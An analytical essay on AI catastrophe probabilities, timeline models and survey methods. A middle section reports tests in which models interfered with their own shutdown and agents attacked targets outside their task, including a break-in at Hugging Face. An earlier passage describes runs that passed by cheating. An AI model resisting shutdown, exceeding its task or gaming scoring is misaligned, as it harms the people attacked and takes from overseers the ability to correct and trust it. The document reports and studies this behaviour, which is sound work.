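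Judgment also affects the measurement. In June METR published three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours) and said that none of them was robust. They differed in how METR scored cheating, meaning runs in which the model found a way to pass without doing the task as intended. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, it would take 346 days to reach a working month from 11.3 hours and 110 days from 71 hours, while a model at 270 hours has already passed it.

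None of these dates is a forecast of catastrophe. A model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks in a collection of mostly well-defined software problems. To predict when AI research will be automated, and then when systems could overpower humanity, a forecaster has to decide what horizon each would require, which nobody has measured.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of the whole field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND. Language models did most of the drafting, while RAND staff directed the work and checked the facts. Sarma and colleagues think some inputs help predict the near future, such as trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware. But they found little independent validation of the most influential timeline models, and few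 forecasts whose target dates have passed. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of AI catastrophe. In it, AI systems take over the work of programmers and then AI researchers, and each generation helps to build the next. In one of the story's two endings, a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone. The story relied on a mathematical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming work of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply.

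One version of the model started from METR's measured horizons. The authors used their own judgment for most of the other inputs, including the horizon a superhuman coder would need, how much AI would speed up AI research along the way, and the probability that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. In the faster case, they assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

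In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The most serious objection concerned the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, the next 4.05, and so on. These times add up to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so after 50 months the horizon has doubled infinitely many times. The end date is the same whether the horizon starts at one second or one hour. In this version, the assumed shape of the curve largely determined the forecast, and the measured horizons mattered much less than readers might have thought. titotal found little theoretical or empirical support for that shape. titotal also found that parts of the code did not match the written description, and that a curve in a graph the model's authors had shared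 publicly did not come from their model.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario and the model, accepted some of these criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. He argued that people can work on projects of any length, so an AI that fully matched them would have an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. He also thought that an AI able to do a one-year task has probably learned most of what it needs for a two-year task. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't show when it begins or that each doubling takes 10% less time.

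In December 2025 the authors replaced the model and moved their forecast for the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. They revised their timelines again in April 2026, assuming that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Outsiders could find these problems because the authors had published their code and inputs. The exchange improved the model, but its most important inputs are still not measured.

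The scenario's later steps depend even more on judgment. The timeline model stops at a superhuman coder and doesn't estimate the probability that AI kills anyone. Readers could accept the whole model and still think people would keep control of AI.

### What a theorem shows about power

Some of the case for AI risk draws on mathematical results rather than anyone's stated probability. Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in certain environments, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

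In a simple example, an agent can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Its goal ranks the four outcomes, and every ranking is equally likely. Shutdown comes first in a quarter of the rankings, so for the other three-quarters of possible goals the best plan is to avoid it, even if the agent does not value survival for its own sake. If staying on gave access to 999 outcomes, avoiding shutdown would be best for 99.9% of possible goals.

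The proof covers environments with a finite number of situations and a suitable symmetry between the available outcomes. It applies to agents that know how their environment works and always choose the best action. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the idea in 2022 to many agents that do not choose perfectly. Anyone can check the proofs, including people who dismiss AI risk.

The result does not carry over directly to real AI systems, because the theorem counts all goals equally, while developers train a system to follow instructions and penalize it for behaviour they dislike. In the small example, if training made the system rank shutdown first whenever its user asked for it, the other rankings would not matter. The third step in Carlsmith's argument depends on whether training will reliably produce such goals in very capable systems, which the theorem cannot establish. The theorem also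 does not show whether a system that sought power would succeed.

### Tests in which models overstepped their instructions

Tests can show how real systems behave, at least in the situations the testers set up. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown in some runs, and a few did so even when instructed to allow it.

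Nobody disputed the counts, but it was less clear why the models had interfered. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the interference disappeared when they told the models plainly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. This suggests that, at least in that setting, the models were confused by conflicting instructions rather than driven to survive. A model that resists shutdown because it has misread its instructions is still a problem, but a different one from the problem in Carlsmith's argument, and clearer instructions may fix it.

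More recent systems have gone further. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated network, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, but that is an interpretation of the records, whereas the break-in itself was observed.

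Results like these are evidence for the first half of Carlsmith's argument. They show that developers can build systems that plan and act, and that those systems sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for. They don't depend on anyone's p(doom), and they should make people more confident that such systems are difficult to control. But breaking into one company is far from doing $1 trillion of damage, his fourth step, and further still from permanently disempowering humanity. No test has measured whether an AI system could do that against people and other AI systems trying to stop it. Anyone who estimates a probability of extinction from a 29.2% attack rate in a simulation has to rely on judgment for every step in between.

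### An argument without a percentage

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is perhaps the best-known case for expecting human extinction from AI. It makes a conditional claim, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and gives no percentage.

Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that a very capable system will end up wanting things its makers never intended. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but produced people who invented contraception. They argue that keeping humans alive would best serve very few of the goals a system might end up with, since people use resources and could build a rival.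 In their view, a superintelligence would win a conflict and leave no survivors to try again, so humanity would have to get alignment right the first time it mattered.

Some people who make confident claims about AI existential risk defend their confidence by distinguishing hard predictions from easy ones. Nobody can say which moves a strong chess program will play against an amateur, but it is easy to predict that the program will win. Similarly, they think people can predict that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing how the conflict would unfold.

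Parts of this argument can be checked. Training works roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and tests have found unintended behaviour. The chess comparison is reasonable if the opponent is far stronger in every way that matters. But they are making a judgment when they infer lethal goals in much stronger models from odd behaviour in today's, and when they claim that practice on weaker systems will not prepare people well enough for the first dangerous one. The comparison with evolution doesn't settle either point, because AI developers can inspect a system, test it and retrain it many times before they release it, and evolution could do nothing similar. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to kill everyone is a poor guide to one that could.

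"Everyone dies" expresses near certainty, so it needs as much support as a stated 95% would. Leaving out the number protects the argument from charges of false precision, but it also makes the argument harder to analyze, because readers cannot see which step its authors are least sure of.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), critics from the AI company Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community, so they respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead. They have a stake in this, since others accuse their own work of endangering the world, but their complaint is partly right. Carlsmith's argument overlaps with Yudkowsky and Soares's, but refuting one would not refute the other. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that people will notice early failures and correct them,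 while Yudkowsky and Soares expect that one mistake with the first superintelligence will be enough to cause catastrophe.

### Models built from measured inputs

Engineers in other fields have found ways to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of a disaster at a nuclear plant by breaking it down into smaller failures for which there were records. If a pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and its backup fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times.

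Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, examine whether something similar could work for AI, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Lohn, who used the die to explain uncertainty, is a co-author. The basic obstacle they see is that people cannot list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, because it operates in open-ended settings, whereas a nuclear engineer can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models are supposed to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but the code doesn't define these methods, and researchers have not agreed on what they are.

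Jackson and colleagues compare two current proposals for estimating AI risk. In the first, analysts use scenarios to trace how a particular harm could come about, such as a criminal using AI to attack a power grid, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. The second uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. When new evidence arrives from a capability test or a real incident, analysts can update the probabilities throughout the network.

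The updating follows a fixed rule, and a small invented example shows where judgment enters. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model can seriously help with a certain kind of attack. They also think that a model with this ability would pass a particular test 80% of the time, and a model without it 20% of the time. The model passes. The probability that it has the ability is now

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.31

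If the experts had started from 1% instead of 10%, the same test result would have raised their estimate to only 4%. The test result is a measurement and Bayes' rule is a proven theorem, but the experts have to use their judgment to choose the starting probability. They also have to judge the 80% and 20% figures, unless someone has tried the test on many models whose abilities are already known.

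For cyberattacks, analysts can replace some of these judgments with data, because attacks are frequent and investigators study them. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on misuse, through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cover only part of the risk that people lose control of AI, and they do not model any of these risks completely. They note that even when a network describes the steps well, it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities for them from experts. A step such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity has no equivalent of the pump records, so a modeller would have to ask experts for opinions like those that Carlsmith's reviewers and Bates's respondents gave.

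## The published probabilities and what each one refers to

The best-known estimates of AI risk are mostly answers to different questions. The table gives six personal figures that journalists often quote and four from surveys and panels. The group figures are medians, so half the respondents gave a higher answer and half a lower one. "Not stated" means the press reports or the survey question left the item out.

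| Who | Number | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% to 99.999999% | AI ends humanity | Not stated | Not stated | 2024 |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated | 2024 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | Not stated | 2024 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | 2025 (the 25%) |
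| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% | AI kills off humankind | Not stated | Not stated | 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | Not stated | September 2026 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not stated | Not stated | October 2023 |
| AI researchers, next AI Impacts survey | 10% | The same | Not stated | Not stated | December 2024 |
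| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | None | 2022 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | None (also asked for slow and rapid AI progress) | May–June 2026 |

Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in tournaments on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions.

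### Tracing the personal figures

Hubinger's figure is the easiest to trace because he posted it himself and specified the event and the deadline. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, the figure was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and he later called the risk from current models low. Some of the press credited the figure to Jacob Coxon, but he gave no percentage. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

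That phrase may explain why some reports shortened Hubinger's deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the deadline correctly in the article, but the summary above it says "this decade". Hubinger's decade ends in 2036 and this one in about four years, so the summary assigns the same risk to less than half the time.

*Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in The Conversation, cites Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He had similarly told CNN earlier that such numbers are wild guesses. He was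 also only agreeing that someone else's 10% figure was not unreasonable, which is a weaker claim than giving his own estimate.

The other personal figures vary between sources or have an unclear meaning. Yampolskiy's is 99.9% in Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?*, 99.99% in Axios and 99.999999% in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. The first leaves humanity one chance in a thousand, and the last leaves it one in 100 million. Musk's is 10–20% in TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* and 10–30% in Shendruk's list. Amodei's "really, really badly" could mean extinction, a war or a lasting dictatorship.

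The press gives LeCun's estimate as "below 0.01%", but he may never have stated that number. He seems to have said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. If the chance of an asteroid doing so this century is below one in a million, his comparison implies a probability at least a hundred times lower than the reported one.

### Extinction, disempowerment or mass death

One person can honestly hold several p(doom)s, one for each meaning of "doom". Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. At about the same time, Christiano gave 46% for a wider event, that humanity "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists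 only the 46%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that by September 2026 Christiano was warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same people gave different probabilities depending on the event they were forecasting. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger explains that participants forecast both extinction and the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. For AI by 2100, the median AI expert gave 3% for extinction and 12% for the wider catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and about 2.1%. A sceptic could accurately quote 0.38% from this tournament, and a campaigner could accurately quote 12%.

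Some researchers use a much lower threshold. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A large enough cyberattack could meet that definition without killing anyone. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such an outcome by 2030.

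Summaries often omit part of the event that a probability refers to. The AI Impacts surveys asked about extinction *or* similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 14.4% average from the 2023 survey as "extinction risk".

### Ten years, a century or no deadline

To work out a long-term estimate from a short-term one, or the reverse, we need to know how the person expects the risk to change over time. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate. If the risk stayed the same in every later decade, the chance by 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to peak when companies first build superintelligence. If they think humanity would be fairly safe after surviving that period, they might put the risk at 10% for the decade and only 12%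 by 2100.

The same applies to Hinton's figures. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over one decade becomes 27% over three decades, which is above his earlier range of 10–20%. He may have become more worried, or he may expect the risk to fall after the first decade.

When a survey question gives no deadline, each respondent has to choose one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 AI Impacts question, which referred only to "future AI advances". The average answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. A version with a 100-year limit had an average of 14.4% and the same median, so leaving out the deadline seems to have made little difference in this case.

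Opposed camps can give similar estimates when the deadline is much longer and the event is broader. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and people concerned about AI were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe this century. But when the question covered severe harms in general over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

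### Assumptions about AI progress and safety

Some figures assume that someone builds very advanced AI, while others include the chance that nobody does. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that the AI or people using it would then act against humanity on a large scale. Someone who agreed with the second estimate but was certain that human-level AI would arrive would report a much higher figure.

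Lists of p(doom)s often leave out the assumptions behind the estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 50% for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In a 2022 essay about what might happen if transformative AI arrived very soon, he had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The 50% figure leaves out both that range and the assumption about timing.

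A p(doom) estimate also depends on how the forecaster expects people to respond to the danger. Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, implies a p(doom) of 40% in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* and explains that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His figure would presumably rise a great deal if he became convinced that nobody would pause AI development. Someone else might be just as worried about unregulated AI but report 5% because they expect governments to step in.

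*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a version of the AI Impacts question with an added remark about "unimpeded" development. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper lists the added remark and the fact that the audience had chosen to attend as possible reasons their answers differed from those of AI researchers.

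Differences in the conditions that questions set do not explain every gap between the estimates. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked people to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That assumption should make an AI catastrophe more likely, but *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports an average of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 16.2% for the question without that assumption. The two questions had different answer formats, which may account for some of the difference.

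### A person's own view and an adjusted one

In June 2024, Hinton said he personally put the risk at over 50%, but at 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Either figure would be an honest answer to "what is your p(doom)?" For example, if someone's own estimate is 50% and they give three times as much weight to their colleagues' average of 5% as to their own figure, their adjusted estimate is (50 + 3 × 5)/4, or about 16%.

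Adjusting an estimate towards those of colleagues makes sense if the colleagues are about as well informed and have thought about the problem separately. But few people say whether they have adjusted the number they give. If ten people have each adjusted towards the others, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate judgments would be.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that specifies most of these details. The panel began in June 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

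Participants gave probabilities under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' figures under these scenarios. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the figures with no scenario assumed.

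| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario assumed | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the experts' figure is more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but not on whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

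Under rapid progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The institute also calculated how much of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about an enormous catastrophe, but not about a smaller one. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%. People can therefore think such an event is likely and still give a low p(doom).

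The median expert probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 was 12% in the 2022 tournament and 5% in the panel in 2026. The superforecaster median barely changed, from 2.1% to 2.4%. The two projects recruited different groups of experts, so the lower expert figure does not show that experts became less worried.

A simple example shows how far people can differ while agreeing about AI's dangers. Imagine a forecaster who accepts both of the experts' figures for 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall probability is

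0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

If she thinks it has an 80% chance, the answer is

0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 2% = 8.4%

Her estimate more than doubles although she has not changed her mind about how dangerous either kind of progress would be.

Using only two scenarios is a simplification, because progress could fall between them and what happens after 2030 also matters. Readers also can't infer from the experts' overall 5% how likely the experts think rapid progress is. In the example, a forecaster would need to give rapid progress a 37.5% chance to reach 5%, but the panel's three figures are separate medians and may come from three different people.

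### The spread on identical questions

Estimates still differ widely when everyone answers the same question. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts analyzed responses from 1,580 researchers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, across three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, 26% gave a probability of at least 25%. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the lowest quarter of answers were at or below 1%.

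In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal examined individual answers from the 2022 tournament, where participants also had the same event and deadline. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold difference. Their near-term answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

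The typical answers of different groups were closer together than the answers within each group. The median AI expert's estimate of the probability of extinction was about 8 times the median superforecaster's for 2100, about 36 times for 2050, and about 200 times for 2030. People who work on existential risk tend to give even higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leading figures in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, a broader outcome than the extinction the tournament asked about.

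These ratios make some of the disagreement look more important than it is. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and someone who puts it at one in a trillion would probably support the same policies. For 2030, the 200-fold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters amounts to only 0.02 percentage points, while the 8-fold gap for 2100 amounts to 2.6 points. The disagreement that matters most is between people who think the risk is negligible and people who put it at 10% or more. Excluding the highest and lowest 5% of non-zero answers from the tournament's experts and superforecasters does not remove this disagreement, because the remaining answers still range from about one in a million to 37%.

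titotal suggests several reasons for such a wide spread. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion or so, but there is no similar lower limit on the probability of extinction. Multiplying many uncertain steps makes things worse. If two people consider six steps and one gives each step three times the probability the other does, their totals differ by a factor of 3⁶, or 729.

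People also sometimes choose a moderate probability because it seems humble. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because ruling it out with 99% confidence would feel arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is some 700 times too high. Someone who reasoned about AI in the same way would give a few per cent however small the real risk was, and would have no equivalent of the geological record to check that answer against.

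## How the way of asking changes the answer

Anyone surveying a group about the probability of human extinction from AI has to decide whom to ask, how to get them to reply, how to word the question, what form the answers should take and how to combine them into one number. Each decision can change the result even if nobody changes their mind about AI. The best-documented example is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016, varying some of the wording to see how the answers change.

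### Who gets the survey and who replies

For the October 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for contact details for everyone who had published at six leading AI research venues. It wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those it reached. It offered $50 for taking part and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about extinction would have no special reason to accept.

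Critics have called the survey's 15% response rate too low. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that this rate is normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

The response rate matters less than whether the people who replied think differently from those who did not. Grace is defending her own work, but she has some good evidence. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction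 or similar disempowerment, the same as the median for the whole sample.

This makes it unlikely that committed AI safety researchers produced the 5%. It doesn't rule out a milder bias, since people who think AI is very important may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on questions about its future, even if they have never thought about extinction. The differences in response rates that AI Impacts could measure suggest biases in both directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with first degrees from Asia also replied less often than average, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

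The choice of population can matter far more than who replies within it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the self-selected audience at the Harvard event gave a median in the 40–60% band. However, the audience picked from a list of ranges, whereas the researchers typed in a number, and the audience answered more than two years after the researchers did.

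Some researchers have used language models in place of human respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. Because these models are trained on human writing, including many published estimates of AI risk, their 10% is not independent support for anyone's figure.

### Three versions of one question

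AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its main question about extinction. Grace and colleagues got these results in 2023.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

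The last row should not be higher than the first. If people lose control of advanced AI and this ends in extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the first version covers every case in the last one, and others. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But random assignment should make the three groups alike, so if the answers were coherent, the estimate for the first version would have been at least as high as the estimate for the last.

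In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people thought a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. A specific cause makes an event easier to imagine. Naming a mechanism such as "inability to control" in a question about AI risk may have the same effect, and so lead people to give higher estimates.

The survey's separate question about an "extremely bad" outcome also had a median of 5%, but its mean was lower, at 9%. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have discouraged very high answers.

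None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people survived. Grace concedes that this leaves the probability of literal extinction unclear, and that some respondents wrote comments about other kinds of disaster.

### Two dates 69 years apart

Wording had a much larger effect on the survey's timelines. AI Impacts asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for full automation of labor should be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence.

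In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Korzekwa and their co-authors report a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were only about what machines would be able to do. Part of the explanation may be that respondents to the labour questions first considered particular jobs. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find full automation harder to imagine than someone who has read an abstract phrase about tasks.

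In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the number of years until the probability of the machines arriving would reach fixed levels, such as 50%. Others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average crosses 50% in 2047, but that year may not be close to what most respondents expected. If half of them were certain that the machines would arrive by 2030 and the other half were certain of a date after 2100, the average would stay at 50% for 70 years.

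AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against reducing the results to a single year. It suggests saying that the surveyed experts see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This is much harder to quote than 2047, but the single year hides how much the answer depends on the question.

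### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 (10%) replied. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

On the general version of the extinction question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so half of the researchers answered between 1% and 25%.

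The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed, and the small rise in the mean is a better guide. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, so the median usually jumps from one of these to the next. Across the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been lower, quite possibly 5%.

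If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their 51% share of the sample would correspond to only 34% of the field. There is no evidence of so large a bias, and even a bias of that size would explain only part of the 51%.

The two dates moved closer together but remained inconsistent, at 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of all occupations. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. It also thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys like this may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The results were 21 months old when they came out, so they don't reflect anything researchers learned from the models and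 incidents of 2025 and 2026.

### What the payment rewards

AI Impacts pays respondents $50 whatever they answer, which encourages them to reply but gives them no reason to think hard about the answer. Rewarding accuracy would not work in the usual way, since nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament therefore rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

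More time and effort do not seem to produce agreement. In the institute's later collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the 11 participants on each side spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments but had barely moved closer. So the spread in the AI Impacts surveys is probably not due only to people answering quickly for $50.

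### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public about extinction. In one experiment, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X" rather than as a percentage. Their estimates were almost a million times lower, a change that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

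The new format and the added examples could each have lowered the estimates. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely has few natural answers. With "1 in X", it is as easy to write a billion as a thousand. Given the lightning example, many people will feel that the end of humanity must be less likely than death by lightning, and will pick a number well above 300,000. Because the institute made both changes at once, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

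A difference in answers between formats doesn't show which answer is better. Neither the rate of lightning deaths, which comes from counting them, nor the percentage scale contains any information about AI. If the same person would say 5% in one format and 1 in 20 million in the other, they probably have no settled probability, just a sense that extinction is unlikely.

AI Impacts doubts that this is a serious problem for its own surveys. Grace argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. She also says that researchers who have thought a lot about the social impact of such machines give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who have not.

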